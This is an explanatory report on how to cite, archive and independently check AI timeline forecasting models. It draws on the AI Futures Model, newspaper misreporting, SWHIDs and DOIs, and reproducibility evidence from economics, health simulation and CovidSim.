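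A journalist who quotes a forecast date is using a model's output and should cite the version that produced it, but someone who writes only that several groups have modelled AI speeding up its own development can cite the projects.

### Identifiers calculated from the files

A DOI leads to whatever files the archive has stored under it. A SWHID, or SoftWare Hash IDentifier, lets a reader check the files themselves. A computer calculates it with a hash function, which turns content of any length into a short code. Changing a single character changes the whole code. Here are the SWHIDs of two text files that contain only the line "version 1" and the line "version 2":

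```
swh:1:cnt:83baae61804e65cc73a7201a7252750c76066a30
swh:1:cnt:1f7a7a472abf3dd9643fd615f6da379c4acb3e3a
```

The letters `cnt` mean that the identifier is for the content of one file. Folders, commits, releases and whole repositories have their own codes. A folder's SWHID is calculated from the names and identifiers of everything inside it, so changing one number in one input file changes the identifier of the whole replication package.

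To check a copy, a reader calculates its SWHID and compares it with the published one. Anyone with the files can do this without a registry or central authority (Standards Council of Canada, *ISO/IEC 18670:2025*, 2025). The check works wherever the copy came from, even if someone has renamed the repository.

Software Heritage, an archive of source code, developed the system for its own collection, which now has more than 50 billion items. The SWHID became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, on 23 April 2025, and ISO (2025) lists the first edition as published. Software Heritage's *One Year of SWHID as the ISO/IEC 18670 International Standard* (2026) reported working implementations in Rust, Python and Go, and public tests to keep them consistent.

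METR kept the name TH1.1 for its time horizons after correcting them in March 2026, so the name alone does not identify which estimates a forecasting model used. Publishing the SWHID of the data file would have identified them, because a file with different numbers has a different SWHID.

Readers can't use the identifier to recover a file that nobody kept or to tell which of two versions is newer. A forecasting group therefore still needs to deposit the file and give it a version number.

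### The citation file

Developers can tell people how to cite a model by adding a small text file to the repository. The usual format is called `CITATION.cff`, and GitHub uses it to display a ready-made reference. For the three-input model, it might look like this:

```
cff-version: 1.2.0
message: "If you quote a result, please cite this version."
type: software
title: "Three-input timeline model"
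authors:
  - name: "Example Forecasting Group"
version: 1.1.0
date-released: 2026-08-16
license: MIT
doi: 10.5281/zenodo.0000000
```

If Zenodo archives a GitHub release automatically, it assigns the version's DOI only after the developers have finished the files, so the citation file can give the concept DOI instead and use the `version` line to show which release it is. The file can't include the SWHID of the whole package, because adding it would change the package and therefore the SWHID. The SWHID fits better in the release announcement.

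Developers also have to update the file with every release. If they forget, GitHub will show a reference to the wrong version, which is worse than showing none. A short script can check that the version in the file matches the release tag before each release.

These measures protect against different problems:

| Measure | Protects against | Doesn't protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | Losing track of which commit produced the results | The owner moving the tag or deleting the repository |
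| Deposit in an archive | The owner deleting the files or closing the website | Inputs missing from the deposit |
| DOI for one version | Broken links, and readers getting a newer version by mistake | Mistakes in the model |
| SWHID | Altered or mislabelled copies | The loss of every copy |
| Citation file | Readers guessing the authors, version or DOI | Developers forgetting to update it |

### Websites that change behind the same address

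Most people see AI forecasts on interactive websites, where versions aren't archived automatically. The AI Futures Model has had the same web address since December 2025, but its main page changed in August 2026. It now sets the requirement for the Automated Coder by coding uplift instead of time horizon, and by default it shows Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities instead of a measure based on computing power. A link in an article from January 2026 therefore leads to a different version of the model from the one the article cited.

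One remedy is to cite an archived snapshot. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily news page on a site that tracks AI predictions, links each item to the original article and to a copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The copy's address includes the time of capture, so `20261010075640` means 10 October 2026 at 07:56:40. Anyone can make a copy without the website owner's help. Snapshots work well for articles but less well for interactive models, because a page that runs its calculations on a remote server may stop working in the copy, so whoever makes the snapshot should open it and check that it works.

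Another remedy is a link that stores the user's inputs. *Map of AI Futures*, an interactive flowchart of how AI might develop, lets users share a personal link that contains all their probability estimates. The AI Futures Project's links instead contain the name of a saved forecast. When Lifland and colleagues explained in November how far they had changed their minds, they linked to `daniel-08-16-26`, Kokotajlo's forecast from August, so readers could look up his earlier view without recreating his inputs. The link also selected the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone.

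But storing a model's inputs doesn't preserve its program. Suppose a link to the three-input model stores the inputs that give 28 months. If the developers then change the program so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same link gives 21 months, and the reader sees no sign of the change. A link to a named forecast has the same problem if the website recalculates the result instead of storing it.

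The most reliable solution is to keep old versions selectable, as METR does with its two sets of time horizons. Keeping only an old method selectable isn't enough if the rest of the model changes. The AI Futures Model's website still offers December's time horizon method, but since August that method has run in a program with other changes, including a delay before better software takes effect, so choosing it doesn't reproduce December's forecast.

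A group could give each release a permanent page with the date in its address and have the undated address lead to the newest release. The two addresses would then work like a version DOI and a concept DOI. Because the group could still take the website down, it should also deposit the code in an archive.

Readers who have to cite a website that does none of this can save the link, make a snapshot, download any available results and record the date. The FORCE11 group accepts a download date when a program has no version number. Readers should also record every setting they changed. Ham and colleagues warn against producing figures interactively, because afterwards even the author can't be sure what they did. The same problem arises when someone gets a forecast date by moving sliders.

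### The newspaper reports of January 2026

According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* mistook Lifland's inputs on the AI Futures Model's website for Kokotajlo's view. An explanation in the top left corner of the page had made clear that the inputs were Lifland's.

The same four newspapers compared different kinds of numbers. They compared the old forecast's most likely year, 2027, with the new forecast's result from a single run with every input at its median. The *Washington Post* also compared 2027 with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on social media.

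The papers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but a fair comparison gives a smaller change. The AI Futures Project has published both men's medians for AGI, by which it means AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When it has only a year, it counts from the middle of that year:

| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
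| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The mistaken version lasted for months. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. Both years are wrong. His median had been 2027 for about two years, but he changed it to 2028 in February 2025, before *AI 2027* came out.

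The 2034 date was probably first a forecast for superintelligence, a more demanding milestone than AGI. TechCentral.ie had reported it in January as the new date for superintelligence. Voss's article was also out of date by October, because in April the AI Futures Project had moved its AGI medians earlier by about a year and a half.

The team accepts some of the blame, calling the comparison wrong but "tricky" because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". They then published a table of both, which addresses the cause of the bad comparison. Making Kokotajlo's inputs the website's default helps less, because a visitor could now mistake his dates for the whole team's. Putting the forecaster's name next to each date would be safer than explaining in a corner of the page whose dates they are.

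### A complete forecast citation

A reader needs seven pieces of information to find a forecast again and compare it with another. The example here is a result from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the announcement of the December release:

| Part | Example | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | AI Futures Model, December 2025 release, as corrected on 8 January 2026 | Looking for the number in a later release |
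| Whose inputs | Eli Lifland's | Attributing the date to Kokotajlo |
| Data version | METR's TH1 | Assuming that the model used the faster TH1.1 trend |
| Event | Superhuman coder | Comparing it with a date for the Automated Coder |
| Statistic | Single run with median inputs | Comparing it with a most likely year |
| Conditions | No agreed assumption about deliberate slowdowns | Comparing it with the August 2026 forecasts, which assume none |
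| Date of the forecast | 31 December 2025 | Treating it as the current view |

If the result comes from a deposited version, the citation should also include the DOI. Writers who cite a statistic from an all-things-considered forecast should make clear that the forecaster adjusted the model's output.

TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now thought AI would be able to write code on its own "in the early 2030s, rather than in 2027". The sentence doesn't specify whose forecast it is, what kind of number each date is or exactly what has to happen. With the missing parts filled in, it could read:

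The December 2025 release of the AI Futures Model, as corrected on 8 January 2026, forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031 when run with each of Eli Lifland's inputs at its median and with METR's TH1 data. Run the same way, the time horizon method published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 gave January 2027, if each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. The April model assumed no deliberate slowdown, while the December release had no agreed assumption about one.

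The dates still fit "the early 2030s" and "2027", but they now describe two runs of a program instead of a group's expectations. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 in April 2025, so he did not expect it in 2027. The rewritten version also shows how much the comparison depends on the shape of the trend. With a constant doubling time, the old method gives September 2028, and the delay shrinks from almost five years to just over three.

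Few newspapers would print all of that. A shorter version could read, "In December 2025, a model run using Eli Lifland's middle estimates put the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2031, nearly five years later than a similar run of the group's April model," and link to a reference with the remaining details.

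## Getting the model checked by someone else

Once a release has a permanent address, an outsider can find the right files and test them. A journal's data editor may rerun the package before the journal accepts the article, a volunteer may certify that the code gives the published results, a critic may read the code line by line, or a second team may rebuild the model. These checks take from a few hours to several weeks, and the quicker ones can't find every kind of mistake.

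### What each check costs

Lars Vilhuber, the AEA Data Editor, runs a lab that checks articles with a computational part, including simulations. The lab has handled about 2,791 manuscripts since 2019, and now handles about 400 articles a year. It has prepared 4,470 reports for authors on how to improve their replication packages before publication. That is an average of 1.6 reports per manuscript, so many packages evidently weren't ready the first time.

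Undergraduates do almost all the reruns after about 20 hours of training, and some have no connection with the economics department. A forecasting group could therefore ask a competent programmer, who need not be an AI expert, to rerun its model. But the lab needs a steady budget, and Vilhuber expects the AEA to cut it. The AEA's journals are also starting to use an AI tool from Refine for technical checks on papers at or near the revision stage, according to the American Economic Association's *Member Announcement*.

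The best figures on how long checking takes come from a business journal. Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in Management Science*, recruited more than 700 volunteers to rerun replication packages from nearly 500 articles. The median volunteer spent 4 hours, and the mean was close to 9 because a few packages took far longer than the rest.

CODECHECK offers a similar service to researchers in any field. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, runs it with Daniel Nüst, using funding from Mozilla, according to the Software Sustainability Institute's *Institute Fellow Stephen Eglen's Codecheck initiative confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. A checker reruns the authors' code and publishes a certificate that describes the result. *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011* (Eglen, 2020) reports that the rerun took several hours of computing time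 but was straightforward, because the authors had supplied all their R code and a working container.

Critics who read the code, as titotal did, are usually unpaid and choose what to examine. Rebuilding a model is the slowest kind of check. In Grimm's 2009 exercise, each rebuild took 2 to 12 days, even though the models were fairly simple.

### A program that runs can still be wrong

In the largest recent test of economics and political science, Brodeur and colleagues' *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), teams reran the analyses from 110 articles that 12 leading journals had published in 2022 and 2023. All the journals required authors to share data and code, and most had a data editor. The teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time. They fixed wrong file paths and missing software themselves and didn't count these as failures.

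The teams also found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting minor inconveniences. Some studies contained large numbers of duplicated observations or used a different statistical model from the one the article described. Rerunning the same code repeats these errors. The true share is probably higher, since only about 30% of the packages included both the raw data and the code that cleaned it.

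When the teams changed a reasonable choice in the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant results stayed significant and kept the same direction. The rate fell to 45% when they changed how the study measured its outcome. The closest equivalent in a timeline model is changing the criterion for when AI has reached the milestone, so that is a good place for a checker to start.

More experienced teams found the results less robust, which suggests they were better at spotting weaknesses. Someone with 20 hours of training can check that a program runs, but finding a bad assumption takes more skill and time. The teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article, although the spread was so wide that a typical team may have needed much less.

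In 23 cases somebody also rewrote the analysis in different software. The results differed slightly in 10 of these and substantially in 3. So an independent rewrite is worth having even if the original code runs perfectly.

Brodeur and colleagues say their sample is selective and their reproduction rate may be an upper bound. Older results were much worse. Chang and Li tried to reproduce 67 macroeconomics articles from 2008 to 2013 and succeeded with 22.

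### Health-care simulations

Simulation models of hospitals and clinics resemble AI forecasting models more than most economics does, because they also draw random numbers and depend on many parameters. In *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research*, Heather, Monks and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun eight published models whose code was public. They allowed up to 40 hours for each model, not counting computing time, and could rewrite code or ask the original authors for help.

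The researchers fully reproduced four of the eight models. Two took less than 4 hours and two took 12 to 15. The other four took 18 to 28 hours each, and the share of their results that matched ranged from one in eight to 16 in 17. If the researchers had allowed only minor repairs and a reasonable amount of time, just one of the eight would have passed. A reproduction rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how much time and repair work the checkers put in.

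Most of the problems were ordinary omissions:

| Problem | Models affected |
|---|---|
| Missing code for some tables, figures or other results | 7 of 8 |
| Missing code for scenarios | 6 of the 7 with scenarios |
| Some outputs not calculated by the code | 5 of 8 |
| Parameters in the code that differed from the article | 4 of 8 |
| No licence at first | 4 of 8 |
| No random seed | 3 of 8 |

The mismatched parameters often changed the results a lot. Without a seed, the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from chance or from an error.

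Scores on reporting checklists didn't predict how much of a model's results could be reproduced. The model with the fewest reproduced results met 78% of the applicable STRESS criteria, while one of the fully reproduced models met only 67%. Eight models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the code will work. Some individual items helped, especially a complete list of input parameters, which let the researchers find and correct wrong values in the code.

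These eight models were also unusual in having public code. Of 564 health-care simulation papers from 2019 to 2022, only 8.3% shared their code. In agent-based modelling, when researchers emailed authors who had promised code on request, fewer than 1% replied, and some of those no longer had the code.

*Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* (Heather, Monks and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test on models of infectious disease. In a random sample of 100 papers, 19 shared the necessary code and data, and the checkers fully reproduced 4. Among the 100 most cited papers, 48 shared them, and the checkers fully reproduced 11. The share of papers with code and data that could be fully reproduced was therefore about the same in both groups.

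### Requiring a package and checking it

Journals often start requiring packages and checking them at the same time, so it's hard to tell which of the two helps. *Management Science* did both in 2019. Its editors check that each package is complete and try to run any code, but they don't compare the output with the article.

Before 2019 the journal only encouraged authors to share, and few did. None of 120 randomly chosen articles from 2015 to 2018 has a package on the journal's replication server, according to *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026). Fišar and colleagues compared articles accepted shortly before the policy with later ones:

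| | Before the policy | Under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 332 | 419 |
| Articles with a package | 40 (12%) | 419 (100%) |
| Fully or largely reproduced, as a share of all articles | 6.6% | 67.5% |
| As a share of packages | 55% | 67.5% |
| As a share of packages whose data and software were available to the volunteers | 76% | 95% |

The share of all articles that volunteers could reproduce rose by 61 percentage points, because more articles came with packages and the packages were better. As with two changes to a forecast, the split between these causes depends on which is counted first. If every earlier article had come with a package and 55% of the packages had worked, the share would have risen by 48 points, leaving 13 for better packages. If better packages are counted first, they account for 2 points and more packages account for 59. Either way, most of the gain came from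 more articles having a package.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The 40 early packages came from volunteers. More than half of the packages were in behavioural economics and none were in finance, where data are often commercial. The difference between 55% and 67.5% could also be due to chance. Because the requirement and the completeness check started together, these figures can't separate their effects.

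Other journals required authors to share their data but did little checking, and many of their articles could not be fully reproduced. The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* had one of the first data policies in economics, but only 62 of its 186 relevant articles from 1996 to 2002 had an archive, and a later team reproduced 14. One of the AEA's journals gave replication packages only a cursory review from 2009 to 2018. Students who tried the 162 packages with public data fully reproduced 42% and partly reproduced another 43%.

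More direct evidence for checking comes from the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*, whose staff reran the replication packages for 24 papers. Only four packages needed no changes, and 58% gave results that differed from those in the paper. Requiring packages without rerunning them would have left readers to find these discrepancies.

Checking also seems to make authors comply. In the journals Brodeur and colleagues studied, the share of papers with a package rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came within a year.

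Of the 136 *Management Science* articles that volunteers couldn't reproduce under the new policy, 88% involved data they couldn't get, a problem AI forecasters can avoid. Missing code affected 13%, poor documentation 7%, and in 4% the rerun gave different results. Most inputs to an AI forecast are public measurements or the forecasters' own guesses, so a group that publishes a complete package should aim for the 95% rate rather than the 67.5%.

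A single failed rerun isn't conclusive, however. When two volunteers tested the same package, they disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was at least largely reproducible. Fišar and colleagues used the more favourable verdict, reasoning that a checker is unlikely to get the published numbers by accident.

### CovidSim

The history of CovidSim, an epidemic model from Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London, shows that a successful rerun can leave important questions open. On 16 March 2020 the group published Report 9, which predicted up to half a million deaths in the UK if nobody tried to slow the virus. Many people considered it one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed, but the group didn't release the code immediately.

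The code it later released was a reworked version of the program behind the report. Parts of the original dated from 2005 and 2006. Software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). John Carmack, a well-known video game programmer who helped clean it up, thought the code did better in automated tests than a lot of newer code. He said the bugs were mostly in unused parts of the program.

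Eglen reran the released version for a certificate dated 29 May 2020, published by CODECHECK (2020). This was a bigger job than most reruns, and he did it on a high-performance computer at DAMTP, Cambridge's applied mathematics department, with help from a colleague, Kacper Kornet.

For the certificate, Eglen compared his output with Ferguson's output from the same released code, and the two were identical. He also compared it with the numbers printed in Report 9, and most differed by less than 5%. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* gives three reasons for the differences. The new program gave the same output every time for a given seed and number of processor threads, it used slightly different population files, and its results were averages of ten runs, whereas Report 9 used a single run. Averaging ten runs cuts the sampling error to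 about a third of a single run's.

Only the first comparison is strictly a reproduction. The second shows that a newer version of the model supports the same conclusions as the older one, which is reassuring but doesn't establish that the March program produced the March numbers. In a response to *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, a later study, a reader similarly wrote that a new implementation can add or remove behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions, and asked for broader tests comparing the two programs.

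The group could have answered this by archiving the March program before reworking it, then running both versions with the same inputs. It could also have changed the population files and the number of runs separately to see how much each contributed to the differences. The AI Futures Model needs the same precaution whenever its program changes.

The University of Cambridge made clear that Eglen didn't review the epidemiology. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* did examine the forecasts. It reproduced the March predictions from the March inputs, compared them with what happened, and concluded that the model would have forecast the epidemic well with a higher starting value of R0, the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. The certificate could not have revealed this, because a rerun uses the original inputs even if those inputs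 are wrong.

To find out which of CovidSim's 940 input parameters mattered, Edeling, Crommelin and their colleagues tested 60 and narrowed these to 19. Three inputs caused half the variation in the results: the disease's latency period, the delay before an infected person self-isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing (Medical Xpress, *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations*, 2021). A decision-maker in March 2020 would have learned more from a range of results for those three inputs than from a certificate for one set of values.

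An AI forecast needs both tests too, since a single parameter of the AI Futures Model can move its date by about two decades.

### Checking forecasts that have no journal

No journal editor requires a rerun of the AI Futures Project's models, but the project offers money to people who find mistakes in them. In June 2025 it announced a $500 bounty for titotal.

This was a good use of $500, but the payment covered only the faults the authors accepted at the time, such as the misleading time horizon graph. It didn't cover the faulty speedup formula, because they hadn't examined that part of the critique closely. A bounty gets people to look for errors, but the authors still don't have to investigate every report.

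A bounty also pays nothing to a careful checker who finds no errors, and readers never learn that the check took place. The rate is low for thorough work. If a full check took 13 days, the average for Brodeur's teams, $500 would come to less than $40 a day for the whole team. A fixed fee for completing a rerun, with a bonus for finding errors, would pay checkers even if they found none and would partly address the low rate.

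Forecasters could also copy the Institute for Replication, which led the Brodeur project. It shows authors each report before publication and publishes any reply alongside it. About two-thirds of the checkers found that contact with the authors had improved their reports, and disagreement remained over only 23% of the articles. This kind of exchange would probably have caught titotal's mistaken claim that the April write-up left out the RE-Bench ranges.

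METR provided a different sort of check in February 2026, when one of its researchers published the eight-parameter timeline model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Comparing the two helps to show which conclusions depend on the larger model's extra detail. But the models use different equations and inputs, so a disagreement about dates doesn't show that either program has a bug, and similar dates could come from shared assumptions. A stricter test would turn off the larger model's extra features, give both programs the same inputs and see whether the results agree.

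The people who fund a forecasting group are in the best position to act as a journal would. A donor to the AI Futures Project, for example, could make the last payment depend on an archived package and a rerun by someone outside the group. The donor should also pay for the rerun. In a survey that Heather and colleagues cite, researchers funded by the Wellcome Trust named a lack of skills, time and money as the main obstacles to preparing code for others, and requiring that work without funding it would make those shortages worse.

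The UK Treasury published the Aqua Book, its guidance on the quality of government analysis, in 2015, three years after modelling mistakes led the Department for Transport to cancel a competition for a rail franchise. Under the guidance, checking should be proportionate to what depends on the analysis, and someone who didn't do the work should help to assure its quality. Heather and colleagues teach simulation modellers to use the Aqua Book to plan their checks, and to keep an open log of them throughout the project.

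The Aqua Book doesn't bind independent forecasting groups, but a civil servant who wants to use an AI timeline in official advice has good reason to ask who has checked the model, and could find out from a public log. Proportionality also suits a model with several releases a year, since new equations deserve more scrutiny than an updated data file.

### Would small teams publish less?

The main objection to all this is that small teams have little time, so extra duties would make them publish less or later. Two surveys support the claim that time is short. In one, 65% of researchers named a lack of time for documentation as a barrier to sharing code. In the other, authors at *PLOS Computational Biology* gave lack of time to prepare the code as their most common reason for keeping it private. Delay also matters in a field that moves this fast. For example, waiting for an outside rerun would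 have held up the AI Futures Project's urgent update of November 2026.

Fear of embarrassment may also discourage people. Some of the *PLOS* authors doubted their ability to share code properly, and the insults aimed at CovidSim probably added to such worries. But most reruns don't lead to insults. More than 40% of the checkers in Brodeur's project became more optimistic about their discipline, and only about 5% became more negative.

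Preparing a model for checking also takes less time than it sounds. Heather and colleagues picked out the five recommendations that would have helped their reruns most: add an open licence, make sure the parameters are correct, and share the code for all outputs, all scenarios, and all tables and figures. Apart from adding the licence, authors should already have done these things to write the article, so the extra work is mostly uploading files. Leaving them out took up to 28 hours of the checkers' time per model.

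The following minimum list adds a random seed, an archived copy, a test against past data and a rerun by someone outside the team. Of the times listed, only the last comes from a study. The others are rough estimates for a model with 33 parameters and existing scripts that produce its results.

| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Add an open licence | Author | 10 minutes |
| Upload the code for every scenario, output and graph | Author | 1 hour |
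| Record the seed and software versions, and archive the release | Author | 1 hour |
| Run the model backwards and compare it with past data | Author | 3 hours |
| Compare every parameter in the text with the code | A colleague who didn't write the program | 1 hour 40 minutes, at 3 minutes each |
| Rerun everything on another computer and compare the published numbers | An outsider | 4 hours, the median at *Management Science* |

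The total is about 11 hours per release, of which the author spends roughly five. Four releases a year would take about 44 hours, or a little more than one working week shared among several people. The first release would take longer, particularly if the graphs came from a spreadsheet or someone edited them by hand.

The 4-hour estimate for the rerun could also be too low, because editors had already checked most of those packages for completeness and some volunteers must have stopped early when they couldn't get the data. A group could set a limit of one working day and ask the outsider to publish whatever worked by then. AI coding agents can now do much of the installation and comparison, which should reduce the time needed, but a person outside the team should still choose the tests and read the results.

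The authors can publish an urgent forecast before any of these checks, with the code and a clear "not yet checked" label, then add the outsider's report within, say, two weeks. If the rerun finds an error, the correction goes into the changelog. Rebuilding the model or testing it for 13 days would be excessive for a quarterly change of inputs, but reasonable when a group introduces a new model it expects to use for years.
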